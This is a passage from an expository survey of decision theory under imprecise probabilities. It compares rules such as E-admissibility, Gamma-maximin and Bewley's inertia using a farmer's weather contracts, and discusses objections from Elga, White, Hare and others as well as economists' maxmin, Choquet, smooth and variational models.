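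Jansen and colleagues also propose a rule between the two, with an adjustable tolerance for how far apart those members may be. C is at least as good as A only when p is 0.4 or less, and at least as good as B only when p is 0.6 or more. The rule therefore permits C only if the tolerance covers the gap between 0.4 and 0.6.

When new evidence narrows the credal set, interval dominance, maximality and E-admissibility can remove acts from the permitted list but never add any. Troffaes points out that Gamma-maximin lacks this property. If the farmer learns that p is at least 0.45, the lower expectation of A rises to 4.5, and the Gamma-maximin choice switches from C to A.

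### Tossing a coin between A and B

The farmer could also toss a fair coin and sign A on heads and B on tails. Like Raiffa's coin in the urn example, the toss removes the ambiguity, so before the coin lands the plan is worth 5 at every p, while C is worth only 4. With this option available, C fails maximality as well as E-admissibility, and the coin is the Gamma-maximin choice.

Troffaes argues that maximality permits too much. In his example, an act that yields 2.35 for certain is maximal among six acts. Yet choosing at random between two of the others, with chances of 20% and 80%, gives an expected value of 2.4 in every state. An E-admissible act is never open to this objection, because it is best at some p, and at that p a mixture of other acts only averages expected values that are no higher.

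Walley proved that maximality and E-admissibility permit the same acts whenever the chooser can randomise freely and the credal set is closed, meaning that it includes its boundary. With a closed set, the two rules therefore disagree only when some mixtures are unavailable, as when a town must decide whether to build a dam and the voters won't accept a lottery. In such cases, it is hard to see why a mixture that nobody can choose should count against C.

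Another argument for E-admissibility doesn't depend on coins. Whatever p is, either A or B is worth at least 1 more than C, so a farmer who signs C knows that a better contract was available. But the farmer doesn't know which contract is better. C is worth at most 3 less than the better of A and B, while A is worth 4 less than B if p is 0.3, and B is worth 4 less than A if p is 0.7. Similarly, a doctor may reasonably prescribe a mild drug while knowing that one of two stronger drugs would work better, if she can't tell which and the wrong one would do harm. The argument gives a reason to look for more evidence before signing C, but it doesn't show that signing C is irrational.

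### What pairwise comparison misses

In *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*, Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues asked when comparing acts two at a time is enough to find the acts that are never best. They proved that if an act is best under no distribution in the credal set, some mixture of the E-admissible acts beats it under every distribution in the set. The theorem holds if the credal set is closed, or if it is open (it contains none of its boundary) and there are finitely many acts. The coin toss between A and B that beats C is an example of such a mixture.

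The theorem can fail when the set contains only part of its boundary. One example has three states with probabilities p1, p2 and p3. Act F pays 0.2 in every state. Act G pays 1 in the first state and nothing otherwise, so its expected value is p1. Act H pays −1.8, 1.2 and 0.2 in the three states, so its expected value is 0.2 − (2p1 − p2). The credal set contains the distributions in which p1 is at most 1/3 and p2 is at most 2p1, except those in which p2 equals 2p1 and p1 is at most 0.2.

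H is never best, because it is worth less than F when p1 is 0.2 or less, and when p1 is above 0.2 it is worth at most 0.2 while G is worth more. Yet no option or mixture is worth more than H at every probability in the set. F alone merely ties with H where p2 equals 2p1. A mixture containing any share of G is worth less than 0.2 when p1 is below 0.2, and H can come as close to 0.2 as we like in that region.

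If we add the distribution (0.2, 0.4, 0.4) to the set, all three acts are worth 0.2 under it and H becomes E-admissible. The result under maximality stays the same. Choices among three acts can therefore reveal a difference in belief that no comparison between two acts would show. This matters for the theory, since Savage and his successors recovered beliefs from preferences between two acts, but it has little practical importance, because no farmer could say whether one boundary point belongs to the range.

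### The case against Gamma-maximin

Gamma-maximin has one advantage over E-admissibility: it ranks all the acts, and the ranking of two acts doesn't depend on what else is available. But it violates independence, the principle that if one act is better than another, it remains better after we mix both in the same proportion with a third act. Gamma-maximin ranks C above A because their lower expectations are 4 and 3. Mixing each of them evenly with B reverses the ranking. The mixture of A and B is worth 5 at every p, while the mixture of C and B pays 2 if wet and 7 if dry, so its lower expectation is only 3.5. Under E-admissibility, by contrast, mixing two acts that are not permitted never produces a permitted one.

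Teddy Seidenfeld compared the two rules in 2004 and, as Troffaes reports, argued against Gamma-maximin because of how it handles sequential decisions. To illustrate the problem with the contracts, suppose the farmer chooses the coin toss, which is worth 5, and the coin lands heads. She now holds A, whose lower expectation is 3. The merchant offers to replace it with a guaranteed 3.5, and under Gamma-maximin she accepts. She would also accept after tails. She ends up with 3.5 whatever happens, although C would have paid her 4.

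Under E-admissibility she may keep A, because A is better than a sure 3.5 whenever p is above 0.35. She may also swap, since p might be below 0.35, so the rule allows her to carry out her plan but doesn't require it. Seidenfeld's argument is a strong objection to treating Gamma-maximin as a complete theory of rational choice, but a much weaker objection to using it for a single decision that the chooser can't reopen.

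In Levi's theory, a chooser first finds the E-admissible acts and then selects among them by other considerations, such as security (how bad the worst result could be). A and B both have a worst payment of 0, so security does not favor either.

### Computing the permitted acts

With four contracts and one unknown probability, we can find the permitted acts by hand. Larger problems need linear programming, a standard method for finding the largest or smallest value of a weighted sum whose variables must obey linear limits. Such limits often define a credal set. Jansen and colleagues give an example in which several experts each forecast the payoffs of some stocks. The set contains every distribution under which each stock's expected payoff is between the lowest and the highest forecast. An act's lower expectation is the smallest value of a weighted sum over that set, so one linear program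 finds it.

E-admissibility requires a different kind of program, which searches for a single distribution at which the act is best. For C, the program looks for a p that meets these conditions:

- 0.3 ≤ p ≤ 0.7
- 4 ≥ 10p
- 4 ≥ 10 − 10p
- 4 ≥ 10p − 1

The second condition requires p to be at most 0.4 and the third requires it to be at least 0.6, so no value of p satisfies both and C is not E-admissible.

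According to Troffaes, comparing n acts requires solving 2n optimization problems for interval dominance, n² − n for maximality, and n for E-admissibility, each with extra constraints. For 100 acts, that is 200, 9,900 and 100 problems. Interval dominance never removes a maximal act, so an analyst can use it as a quick first pass, though it is weak as a final rule.

### Bewley's theory and the status quo

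None of the five rules takes account of what the chooser already has, which can decide the choice in the economist Truman Bewley's theory. In *Knightian decision theory. Part I*, first circulated in 1986, Bewley (2002) starts from axioms close to Savage's but drops completeness, the assumption that a person can rank any two options. He proves that someone who satisfies the remaining axioms has a credal set and prefers one act to another exactly when its expected value is higher under every distribution in the set. He then assumes inertia, meaning that a person keeps the status quo unless an alternative is preferred in this sense.

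One of Bewley's reasons was an odd implication of precise probabilities. If two colleagues with the same aims and information each have a precise probability but make different choices, their probabilities must differ, so they should be willing to bet against each other. Such disagreements are common, but bets outside casinos and racetracks are rare. In Bewley's theory, two people bet on an event only if the lowest probability one gives it is above the highest the other gives it. If one colleague's range for a wet season is 0.3 to 0.7 and the other's is 0.6 to 0.9, they will not bet.

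A farmer who already holds contract E will swap it for A, because A is worth 1 more at every p. She will not swap it for B or C, because each is worth less than E at some p in the range. A farmer who holds A, B or C will keep it when offered any of the other three contracts. Three farmers with identical beliefs and aims can therefore hold different contracts indefinitely. Bewley accepts this. In his theory, preferences determine only some behaviour.

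### Prices at which nobody trades

Suppose the farmer holds no contract, and A is an asset that she can buy or sell at a price q. Buying it gives her an expected gain of 10p − q, which is positive for every p in the range only if q is below 3. Selling it short means taking the price now and promising to pay 10 if the season is wet. Her expected gain is then q − 10p, which is positive for every p in the range only if q is above 7. If q is between 3 and 7 she does neither, whereas with a precise p she would trade at any price except 10p.

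Bewley suggests that such gaps may explain why many insurance markets don't exist. An insurer unsure of the odds would ask for a high premium, and a customer who is also unsure would offer a low one. *Uncertainty and Risk in Financial Markets* (Rigotti and Shannon, 2005) gives these preferences to every trader in a general equilibrium model, which works out the prices and trades of a whole economy together. When each credal set has only one member, the model reduces to the standard one.

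Dow and Werlang (1992), in *Uncertainty Aversion, Risk Aversion, and the Optimal Choice of Portfolio*, derived a similar gap from a different theory, in which preferences are complete. Their investor divides wealth between a safe asset and an uncertain one, and gives events weights that need not add up to 1. If wet and dry each get a weight of 0.3, the remaining 0.4 goes to whichever outcome is worse. In the farmer's case, this is the same as valuing each trade at its lower expectation. Buying A then scores 3 − q and selling it short scores q − 7, so neither is attractive when q is between 3 and 7. Dow and Werlang show that the gap widens as the investor becomes more averse to uncertainty. With weights of 0.2, it would run from 2 to 8.

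The two theories give different answers when the person already bears some uncertainty. Suppose the farmer owns B, which pays 10 only if the season is dry. If she also buys A at price q, she gets 10 − q whatever the weather. B alone has a lower expectation of 3, so under worst-case evaluation she should buy A at any price up to 7. In Bewley's theory she still buys only below 3, because the purchase itself must be an improvement at every p, regardless of what she owns. Bewley therefore noted that people who evaluate by the worst case would be keen buyers of insurance.

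This difference is testable in principle. Bewley cites a 1985 study by Einhorn and Hogarth, who found that buyers bid less than sellers asked for insurance against events of vague probability, even when the buyer was the one facing the loss. That fits Bewley's theory better than worst-case evaluation. Ellsberg's urn does not help to decide between the theories in this way, because unanimity leaves most of the bets unranked and Bewley's theory allows any choice among them, including the ones the worst-case rule predicts.

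Under worst-case evaluation, the gap can also appear for someone who owns assets, provided those assets together pay the same amount in every state. A farmer who owns both A and B has 10 for certain and will trade neither while the price of A is between 3 and 7. *Subadditive probabilities and portfolio inertia* (1991) contains a general result of this kind, in which investors who hold positive amounts of every asset still do not trade.

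### Two kinds of preference

Someone may have to sign one of two contracts even if she cannot rank them. *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model* (Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues, 2010) therefore models each person with two preference relations. A preference is objectively rational if the person can convince others that it is right, and subjectively rational if others can't convince her that it is wrong. Under the paper's axioms, the objective relation follows Bewley's unanimity rule and the subjective relation follows Gamma-maximin, with the same credal set for both.

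A principle of caution links the two relations. If a person can't prove that an uncertain act is at least as good as a guaranteed amount, she takes the guarantee. The farmer can prove that A is at least as good as any guaranteed amount up to 3, because A is worth at least 3 at every p. She can't prove this for any larger amount, so she would take that amount over A. A is therefore exactly as good to her as a sure 3, its lower expectation. By the same reasoning, she values every contract at its lower expectation, so she chooses C.

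Gilboa and colleagues call this form of caution demanding and note that critics find it unreasonable to judge an act by its worst expected value. The caution is also optional, and without it the subjective relation could use a smaller credal set inside the original one. If the relation also satisfies independence, the smaller set contains just one distribution, and the farmer chooses as if p were, say, 0.6. The theory therefore explains how someone could get from unanimity to Gamma-maximin, but doesn't show that everyone should.

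The theory also differs from Bewley's in what it recommends when neither option is provably better. Suppose a farmer holds A and someone offers her a guaranteed 4 for it. Under the principle of caution she accepts, because she can't prove that A is at least as good as 4. In Bewley's theory she refuses any offer up to 7, because she can't prove that selling is better.

### Does the status quo deserve its privilege?

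Bewley writes that "inertia is not a consequence of rationality", only consistent with it. He defends inertia partly because it prevents exploitation. Suppose a farmer who holds A is willing to swap any contracts she can't rank. If she swaps A for C and then C for E, she ends up 1 worse off at every p. With inertia, she would have refused the first swap.

But other habits would protect her just as well. She could choose as if p were 0.5 whenever unanimity doesn't settle the choice, or she could remember that she once held A and refuse to end up with anything unanimously worse than A. The argument shows that choices over time should be consistent with one another, but it is not a reason to favour the starting point.

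One of Bewley's own examples shows that inertia can leave a person worse off. A person will earn either 3 or 5 in a later period, and gives the low income a probability between 1/6 and 1/3. She borrows 2 today, which is a reasonable plan if nobody will sell her insurance against the low income. A seller then appears, but she declines because buying insurance is not an improvement under every probability in her range. If she had allowed from the start for even a tiny chance of the offer, she could have borrowed slightly more and planned to insure if she could. That plan is better under every probability in her range. Because of inertia, she kept a plan that she had made without considering the offer. Bewley replies that nobody can plan for everything, and that sticking to a plan simplifies life. This is true, but it supports inertia only as a convenience for people with limited time.

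*Status quo bias in decision making* (Samuelson and Zeckhauser, 1988) found that people stay with an existing option disproportionately often, both in experiments and in university staff members' choices of health and retirement plans. These findings don't show that unknown odds are the reason, since people may also stay put because switching takes effort.

A better defence of the status quo is that it sometimes carries information. Gilboa and Wang (2017), in *On Deciding When to Decide*, consider an employee who doesn't know how much to pay into a pension. If the employer has set the default contribution to what most people choose, accepting it may be wise. They add that this can lead to herd behaviour, with many people copying a poor choice.

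Neither wheat nor millet is better at every probability between 0.3 and 0.7, so under inertia a farmer who has always grown wheat keeps growing it, and a neighbour with the same land and forecasts who has always grown millet keeps growing millet. If changing crops is expensive, the table of outcomes should include that cost, which lowers the value of switching. If a long history of growing wheat is evidence about the local weather, the credal set should reflect it. Once both are accounted for, having started with wheat gives the farmer no further reason to keep growing it.

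## Do imprecise probabilities lead to bad bets or bad learning?

Most rules for credal sets let a chooser decline both a trade and its opposite. Critics think this lets people refuse guaranteed money. Others object to imprecise credences themselves, because these credences can respond to evidence in strange ways.

### Elga's two bets

Adam Elga (2010) argued in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* that a perfectly rational person always has precise credences. Suppose a coin has an unknown bias, and a chooser's credence in heads ranges from 0.1 to 0.8. A bookmaker offers her two bets, one right after the other.

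| Bet | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| A | −10 | +15 |
| B | +15 | −10 |

If x is the probability of heads, bet A is worth 15 − 25x and bet B is worth 25x − 10. Bet A is worth taking when x is below 0.6, and bet B when x is above 0.4. Every value of x meets at least one of these conditions, so someone with a precise credence never refuses both bets. Taking both pays 5 however the coin lands.

Elga's argument has three premises:

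1. If imprecise credences can be rational, some acceptable rule must connect them to choices.
2. A rational person will take at least one of the bets if she knows that both are coming, cares only about the money, and learns nothing about the coin in between. Refusing both pays 0, which is 5 less than taking both.
3. No acceptable rule for imprecise credences guarantees that she will take at least one.

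He offers no support for premise 2 beyond asking readers to picture someone who refuses both bets and agree that she has made a mistake. Most of the paper defends premise 3 by going through the possible rules.

Some rules are too permissive. Across the range of probabilities, bet A has an expected value between −5 and 12.5, and bet B between −7.5 and 10. E-admissibility, applied to each bet separately, therefore permits refusing both. Levi accepted this because he thought people need not use the same probability for every choice.

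Other rules are too strict. Under the midpoint rule, the chooser bets as if her credence were 0.45, so a ticket that pays 100 on heads is worth exactly 45 to her. But if her evidence is too vague to determine a credence, it is odd for it to determine a price. Sarah Moss noticed that the rule can also lead people to bet in ways that no one with precise credences would. Suppose an urn holds red, blue and yellow balls in completely unknown proportions, so each colour's probability runs from 0 to 1. The midpoint rule values a ticket that pays 1 on any one colour at 0.5, although the three tickets together pay exactly 1.

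Elga also considers a rule under which acting narrows a person's range of credences. If she refused bet A, her range would narrow to between 0.6 and 0.8, and she would then take bet B. But the same rule implies that someone who puts on a rain poncho should become more confident of rain, although putting it on is no evidence about the weather.

### Looking ahead

The argument fails against gamma-maximin if the chooser thinks about bet B before deciding on bet A. The table gives the lower expectation of her total winnings.

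| | Takes bet B | Refuses bet B |
|---|---|---|
| After taking bet A | 5 | −5 |
| After refusing bet A | −7.5 | 0 |

She can foresee that she will take bet B if she has taken bet A and refuse it otherwise. Her first choice is therefore between ending up with 5 and ending up with 0, so she takes both bets. Sahlin and Weirich defended Gamma-maximin against Elga in *Unsharp sharpness*, and Elga conceded in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012) that his argument fails against the rule.

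Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, proved that this works for any range. If the lower end is above 0.4, the chooser would take bet B even after refusing bet A. If it is 0.4 or less, she must take bet A at the start. The proof assumes that she knows her own credences, expects to keep following the rule and remembers what she did. It does not cover E-admissibility, maximality or interval dominance, which allow her to refuse both bets even when she looks ahead. Chandler also doubts premise 2. Taking both bets is certainly better than taking neither, but the chooser never faces a choice between the two. She decides on one bet at a time, and although being able to bind her later self would be useful, rationality does not require it.

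Anna Mahtani (2016), in *Imprecise Probabilities and Unstable Betting Behaviour*, objected that looking ahead requires people to predict their own bets, which people with imprecise credences usually can't do. Someone with no firm view about rain on a distant day might pay 0.45 for a ticket that pays 1 if it rains, or might refuse on a whim. If she can't tell how she will respond to bet B, she can't do the calculation in the table. This is a good objection to looking ahead as an account of ordinary people. It has less force against someone who has adopted Gamma-maximin as a policy, because the policy makes her bets predictable. Mahtani would say, though, that such a person no longer behaves as people with imprecise credences typically do.

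Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, also argued that Elga's assumptions are too strong. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they think a rule can be legitimate even if it permits refusing both bets. A University of Oxford lecture handout lists a similar defence of E-admissibility and maximality, that permitting a sure loss is not as bad as requiring one. Still, a person who knowingly gives up 5 will want to know why her theory of choice allows it.

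Whoever is right about premise 2, the argument is about how to choose over time. Two people with the same credal set can follow different decision rules, so one may take both bets while the other takes neither. Bradley and Steele add that if the argument worked, it would also show that any two goods can be ranked, which seems too strong a conclusion from a pair of bets.

### Sticking to a plan

Another way out is to choose a whole plan at the start and then carry it out, which philosophers call resolute choice. The chooser has four plans:

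| Plan | Expected value | Best when |
|---|---|---|
| Bet A only | 15 − 25x | x is at most 0.4 |
| Both bets | 5 | x is between 0.4 and 0.6 |
| Bet B only | 25x − 10 | x is at least 0.6 |
| Neither bet | 0 | never |

E-admissibility permits the first three plans and excludes the last, so a chooser who refuses bet A must now take bet B.

Elga uses the example of Sally, who cares only about money, to object to a rule against breaking plans. In one situation, Sally has refused bet A and is now considering bet B. In another, she is offered only bet B. Her beliefs and the possible gains and losses from bet B are the same in both situations, yet the rule requires her to take the bet in the first and lets her refuse it in the second. Elga says that if breaking a plan doesn't bother Sally, this rule is no more plausible than a rule against breaking mirrors. The same objection applies to judging sequences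 of acts without mentioning plans, because Sally's earlier refusal still limits what she may do now.

Defenders of resolute choice reply that people who keep their plans do better by their own standards. Under E-admissibility, keeping a plan seems to require little sacrifice. Bet B on its own was already permitted, so the plan only settles a choice that Sally's beliefs left open and never makes her do something she thinks is worse. Keeping a plan requires more sacrifice under Gamma-maximin. The farmer who tossed a coin between two contracts, for example, would have had to turn down a guaranteed 3.5 that the rule favoured.

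A critic could point out that a person who plans everything this way ends up acting roughly like someone with a single probability, because any E-admissible plan is best at some x in the range. But the evidence doesn't determine which x, and two people with the same evidence may reasonably follow different plans.

### White's coin

The philosopher Roger White devised a puzzle about learning that widens credences. Suppose you know nothing about a claim X. Someone who knows whether X is true writes the true statement, either "X" or "not X", on the heads side of a fair coin and the false one on the tails side. They paint over the coin's original markings so that you can't tell which side is heads. They toss it and it lands with "X" facing up. How confident should you be that it landed heads?

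Before the toss, your credence in heads is exactly 1/2. Let x be the probability that X is true. The coin shows "X" if X is true and it lands heads, or if X is false and it lands tails, so

P("X" is up) = x/2 + (1 − x)/2 = 1/2

P(heads | "X" is up) = (x/2) / (1/2) = x

P(heads | "not X" is up) = 1 − x

You know nothing about X, so x runs from 0 to 1. Your credence in heads therefore widens from exactly 1/2 to the whole range from 0 to 1 whether you see "X" or "not X". This widening, which happens whatever you learn, is called dilation.

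White thought this showed a defect in imprecise credences. The writing on the coin seems irrelevant to how it landed. Besides, if you already know that in a minute your credence will be the whole range from 0 to 1, it seems you should adopt that credence now. This second complaint relies on reflection, the principle that your present credence should match the one you expect to have later.

But the writing is irrelevant only if x is exactly 1/2. If X is very probably true, seeing "X" is strong evidence for heads, and if X is very probably false, it is strong evidence for tails. You don't know which of these applies. Each distribution in the credal set also obeys reflection. With x = 0.9, the credence in heads goes to 0.9 on seeing "X" and to 0.1 on seeing "not X", and the average is 1/2. The ranges after "X" and "not X" are identical, but the distributions that give heads a high probability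 after "X" give it a low probability after "not X". As with Ellsberg's urn, the ranges leave out information that the credal set contains.

The puzzle is also strange partly for reasons unrelated to imprecision. Hart and Titelbaum suggest that people find it hard to learn from statements like "heads if and only if X", even with precise credences. Someone who is 90% sure of X should become 90% sure of heads on learning such a statement, a result that also surprises many people.

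Dilation results from the beliefs and how they are updated, so changing the decision rule would not remove it. But it seems tolerable. If each member of a committee had a precise but different opinion about X, they would all agree on the chance of heads before the toss and disagree after seeing the coin, and none of them would have reasoned badly.

### Paying not to look

Dilation is a bigger problem when you have to act on your probabilities. Suppose a ticket costs 0.4 and pays 1 if White's coin landed heads. Before you look at the coin, your expected gain from buying the ticket is 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1. After you look, it could be anything from −0.4 to 0.6. If you follow Gamma-maximin, you will refuse the ticket whichever statement you see. You can foresee that looking would reduce your expected gain from 0.1 to 0, so you would pay up to 0.1 not to look.

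This conflicts with a theorem that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1967. Roughly, free information never lowers the expected value of a decision for someone who has precise credences, updates them in the standard way and maximises expected utility. After looking, she can still do whatever she would have done without looking, and she may find a better option. With x = 0.9, for example, she buys the ticket on seeing "X", for an expected gain of 0.5, and refuses it on seeing "not X". Each happens half the time, so her expected gain is 0.25 if she looks, compared with 0.1 if she buys without looking. Looking makes no difference when x is between 0.4 and 0.6, and it never lowers her expected gain, whatever the value of x.

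The theorem fails for Gamma-maximin because the worst case changes with what you see. If you see "X", the worst case for the ticket is that X is false, and if you see "not X", it is that X is true. You refuse the ticket either way, but no single view about X would justify both refusals.

In a 2016 paper, Bradley and Steele partly rescued Good's result. They preferred rules that at most permit people to avoid free evidence over rules that can require it. E-admissibility does better than Gamma-maximin here, since it lets you buy the ticket after looking. But it also lets you refuse, so looking could still lose you 0.1. In this case, you can rule out that loss by sticking to a plan. The plan "look, then buy whatever it shows" is worth 0.1 at every x, the same as buying without looking, so paying to avoid the information is worse at every x. The beliefs are the same in all three treatments, and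 paying not to look comes from applying Gamma-maximin afresh after each piece of news.

### Two boxes and a small bonus

The philosopher Caspar Hare devised a related puzzle about unranked options. He used goods such as a Fabergé egg and a wedding album, but two contracts also work. One pays 10 if the season is wet, the other pays 10 if it is dry, and the probability of a wet season is between 0.3 and 0.7. A fair coin decides which contract goes in the left box and which in the right, and you can't see inside. Someone then adds 0.1 to the right box. Which box should you take?

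The right-hand box seems the obvious choice, because it gives you the same chance of each contract plus a bonus. But suppose you found out how the coin had landed. You would then be comparing one contract, worth between 3 and 7, with the other contract plus 0.1, worth between 3.1 and 7.1. The bonus is too small to make either option clearly better, so you would have no preference. You already know this would be true however the coin landed, so it can seem odd to insist on the right-hand box now when you would not insist on it if you knew more.

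Someone who can rank every pair of options never faces this conflict, so the case counts against leaving options unranked. Hare concluded that you should take the bonus. For credal sets that answer is hard to reject, because before you look, the left-hand box is worth 5 and the right-hand box 5.1 at every probability in the range. Taking the bonus means giving up the principle that you shouldn't prefer an option if you know you would lose the preference on learning more. But unranked options need not be equally good, so having no preference after you look gives you little reason to ignore the 0.1 beforehand.

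Some philosophers keep the principle and say that you may take either box. Opinion is more evenly divided when the goods are hard to compare, as the egg and the album are, because there is no set of probabilities that all support the same answer. In both versions, the puzzle is about preferences and choice, and it would arise even for someone whose credences were all precise if she had unranked values.

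### Priors that never learn

Belief inertia is a more direct problem for the beliefs. Suppose a coin lands heads either 90% of the time (hypothesis 1) or 10% of the time (hypothesis 2), and you have no idea which. If you start with a probability x for hypothesis 1, after some evidence your new probability is

p₁x / (p₂ + (p₁ − p₂)x)

where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of the evidence under the two hypotheses. After ten heads in a row, p₁ is about 3.5 billion times p₂, so someone who started at x = 0.5 is now almost certain of hypothesis 1. But if your credal set contains every x from 0 to 1, your new range also runs from 0 to 1. A distribution with x = 0 stays at 0, one with x = 1 stays at 1, and for every number in between there is some starting point that leads to it. To end at 0.5 after ten heads, x must start at about 0.0000000003, and the set includes that value. No finite number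 of tosses will narrow the range.

Walley was not troubled by this, because he thought that a state of complete ignorance is trivial and that priors close to it can learn perfectly well. For example, after four heads, the lower end of a range from 0.01 to 0.99 rises to about 0.985. Susanna Rinard drew the stronger conclusion that the range from 0 to 1 is never a legitimate state of belief.

Both replies work, but they have a drawback. One attraction of credal sets was that people didn't have to choose a number that their evidence doesn't support, and now they have to choose the ends of a range. This choice matters when evidence is scarce. If the lower end starts at 0.0001, for example, four heads would raise it only to about 0.4. Another suggestion, which also requires choosing a cutoff, is to drop any distribution that gave the evidence a very low probability. A distribution with x near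 0 would be dropped after ten heads, because it gave that result a chance of about one in ten billion.

Inertia is most serious for the view that a credal set should contain every distribution the evidence doesn't rule out, because someone with no evidence would then have to include every distribution. It is a much smaller problem for someone whose range expresses a limited disagreement, such as the farmer with forecasts of 0.3 and 0.7.

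### Can a range be accurate?

Another objection is that imprecise credences are poor estimates of the truth. A common measure of inaccuracy for a precise credence c is (1 − c)² if the event happens and c² if it doesn't. This penalty is strictly proper, which means that a person expects the smallest penalty only from reporting her actual credence. Someone with a credence of 0.7, for example, expects a larger penalty from reporting 0.6 or 0.8.

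Suppose we extend the penalty to a range from 0.3 to 0.7. The range is symmetric between the event and its opposite, so its penalty should be the same, s, whether or not the event happens. A precise credence of 0.5 has a penalty of 0.25 either way. If s is less than 0.25, someone with a credence of 0.5 expects the range to be more accurate than her own credence, and the measure is no longer proper. If s is 0.25 or more, the precise credence is at least as accurate as the range whatever happens, so a person who wants to be accurate has no reason to prefer the range. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane proved more generally in 2012 that no strictly proper rule scores each imprecise forecast with a single number.

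Defenders reply that a score need not be a single number. The same paper includes a strictly proper method that compares several scores in order, using each to break ties on the one before. It relies on Gamma-maximin, or on E-admissibility followed by Gamma-maximin, to choose between forecasts, so any doubts about those rules also apply to it. One could also score each distribution in the credal set separately and report a range of penalties. For a credence range from 0.3 to 0.7 and an event that happens, the penalties would run from 0.09 to 0.49, which is neither better nor worse than the 0.25 penalty for a precise credence of 0.5.

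Miriam Schoenfield drew a different lesson in 2017, arguing that if the evidence ever requires imprecise credences, then rationality must require something besides accuracy, such as a belief no more definite than the evidence. Many defenders of imprecise credences would accept that, since they adopted credal sets to match the evidence. But they must then explain what makes one range better than another on the same evidence. A forecaster with precise credences can be judged by her record of penalties for inaccuracy, but one who always answers "between 0 and 1" is never wrong, even though her answers are useless.

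## How do economists model caution about unknown odds?

An economist who wants to explain savings, insurance or asset prices needs to know what pattern of choices a decision rule implies. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, worked this out for Gamma-maximin. They published the result as a journal article in 1989, and economists call the rule maxmin expected utility. They proved that a person whose preferences satisfy certain axioms chooses as if she had a credal set C and ranked each act f by its lower expectation:

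V(f) = min over P in C of E_P[u(f)]

Here u is utility and E_P is the expected value under the distribution P. Most of the axioms are familiar from expected utility, such as the one that she can rank all acts. Two are distinctive:

- Certainty-independence: if f is better than g, it remains better after we mix both in the same proportion with a guaranteed outcome.
- Uncertainty aversion: if two acts are equally good, a mixture of them is at least as good as either.

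The first axiom applies only to mixing in guaranteed outcomes because mixing in an uncertain act can reverse the ranking, as contract B did for the farmer. B pays in a dry season, so it hedges A, which pays in a wet one. A guaranteed payment can't hedge anything, so mixing it in leaves the ranking unchanged. Under the second axiom, the decision-maker likes hedges, such as the coin toss between A and B.

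Under these two axioms, two acts combined are worth at least the sum of their separate values. For example, A and B are worth 3 each separately, but together they pay 10 for certain. A valuation that has this property and rises in proportion to the stakes is always the smallest of a set of weighted averages. The weights in each average form a probability distribution, and the credal set is the set of these distributions. The axioms determine it uniquely if it is required to be closed and convex (containing all mixtures of its members).

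With the full credal set for Ellsberg's urn, the rule gives his pattern of choices but values bet II at 0, which is extreme because the chooser would swap the bet for a penny. The theory doesn't require such a wide set, though. Someone who values bet II at 0.2 behaves as if the lowest probability of blue were 0.2. She may believe that, or she may believe that the probability could be anything from 0 to 2/3 and be only mildly cautious. The credal set in this theory therefore mixes a person's information with her attitude to it.

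### Other ways to score an uncertain act

Schmeidler had already developed a different theory, Choquet expected utility, which gives each event a weight v. The weights of an event and its opposite need not add up to 1. If an act's possible utilities are x₁ > x₂ > … > xₙ, its value is

V(f) = xₙ + Σ (xᵢ − xᵢ₊₁) × v(f yields at least xᵢ)

summed over i from 1 to n − 1. Dow and Werlang's investor, who gave "wet" and "dry" a weight of 0.3 each, was using this formula. It can also describe people who like unknown odds. With weights of 0.6 each, contracts A and B would each be worth 6, more than a fair coin toss between them. Maxmin cannot produce this.

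Choquet expected utility and maxmin expected utility agree when the weights are convex, which means that v(A or B) + v(A and B) is never less than v(A) + v(B). The Choquet value is then the lowest expected utility over all the distributions that give every event at least its weight. Neither theory contains the other, because some credal sets don't correspond to any system of weights, and Choquet expected utility also allows weights that aren't convex.

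Alpha-maxmin looks at both ends of the range:

V(f) = α × (lower expectation) + (1 − α) × (upper expectation)

Here α measures pessimism, the reverse of its role in Hurwicz's rule. The formula gives Ellsberg's choices whenever α is above 1/2. The bets can't confirm that it separates what a person knows, the credal set, from how cautious she is, α, as it appears to. For example, with α = 3/4 and a probability of blue between 0 and 2/3, bet II is worth 1/6 and bet III is worth 1/2. Maxmin gives the same values if the probability of blue ranges from 1/6 to 1/2. Like Hurwicz's rule, alpha-maxmin can rank a coin toss between two equally good acts below either of them, which violates uncertainty aversion.

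The smooth model of Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005) uses every distribution, not just the extremes:

V(f) = Σ μ(P) × φ(E_P[u(f)])

The person gives each distribution P a probability μ(P) of being the true one. The function φ reflects her attitude to ambiguity. If φ flattens as its argument rises, she dislikes acts whose expected value varies from one distribution to another. Suppose she thinks it equally likely that the 60 unknown balls are all blue or all yellow, and φ is the square root. Bet II then has an expected value of either 2/3 or 0, so its score is ½√(2/3), or about 0.41, the same as a guaranteed 1/6. The table converts each score into the guaranteed amount that is equally good.

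| Model | Bet I | Bet II | Bet III | Bet IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maxmin | 0.33 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Alpha-maxmin, α = 3/4 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Smooth, φ a square root | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.62 | 0.67 |

The smooth model lets economists use ordinary calculus, because small changes in an act cause small changes in its marginal value. As φ bends more sharply, the model approaches maxmin. The drawback is that the model requires μ, so a person who could not give a probability for blue must now give one for every possible composition of the urn.

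### Penalties instead of a fixed set

In a credal set, a distribution is either in or out. The variational model of Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini (2006) allows degrees of plausibility. It considers every distribution but adds a penalty c(P) to the less credible ones:

V(f) = min over all P of { E_P[u(f)] + c(P) }

Maxmin is the special case in which the penalty is zero inside the credal set and infinite outside it. In general, a lower penalty means more caution. The model relaxes certainty-independence. If two acts are each mixed with the same guaranteed outcome, a person's ranking of them may depend on that outcome's share of the mixture, but not on which outcome it is.

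Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent use a version called the multiplier model. The person has one benchmark distribution Q, and the penalty for P is λR(P‖Q), where

R(P‖Q) = Σ P(s) × log(P(s)/Q(s))

is the relative entropy, a measure of how far P is from Q. The minimum has a simple formula:

V(f) = −λ × log Σ Q(s) × e^(−u(f(s))/λ)

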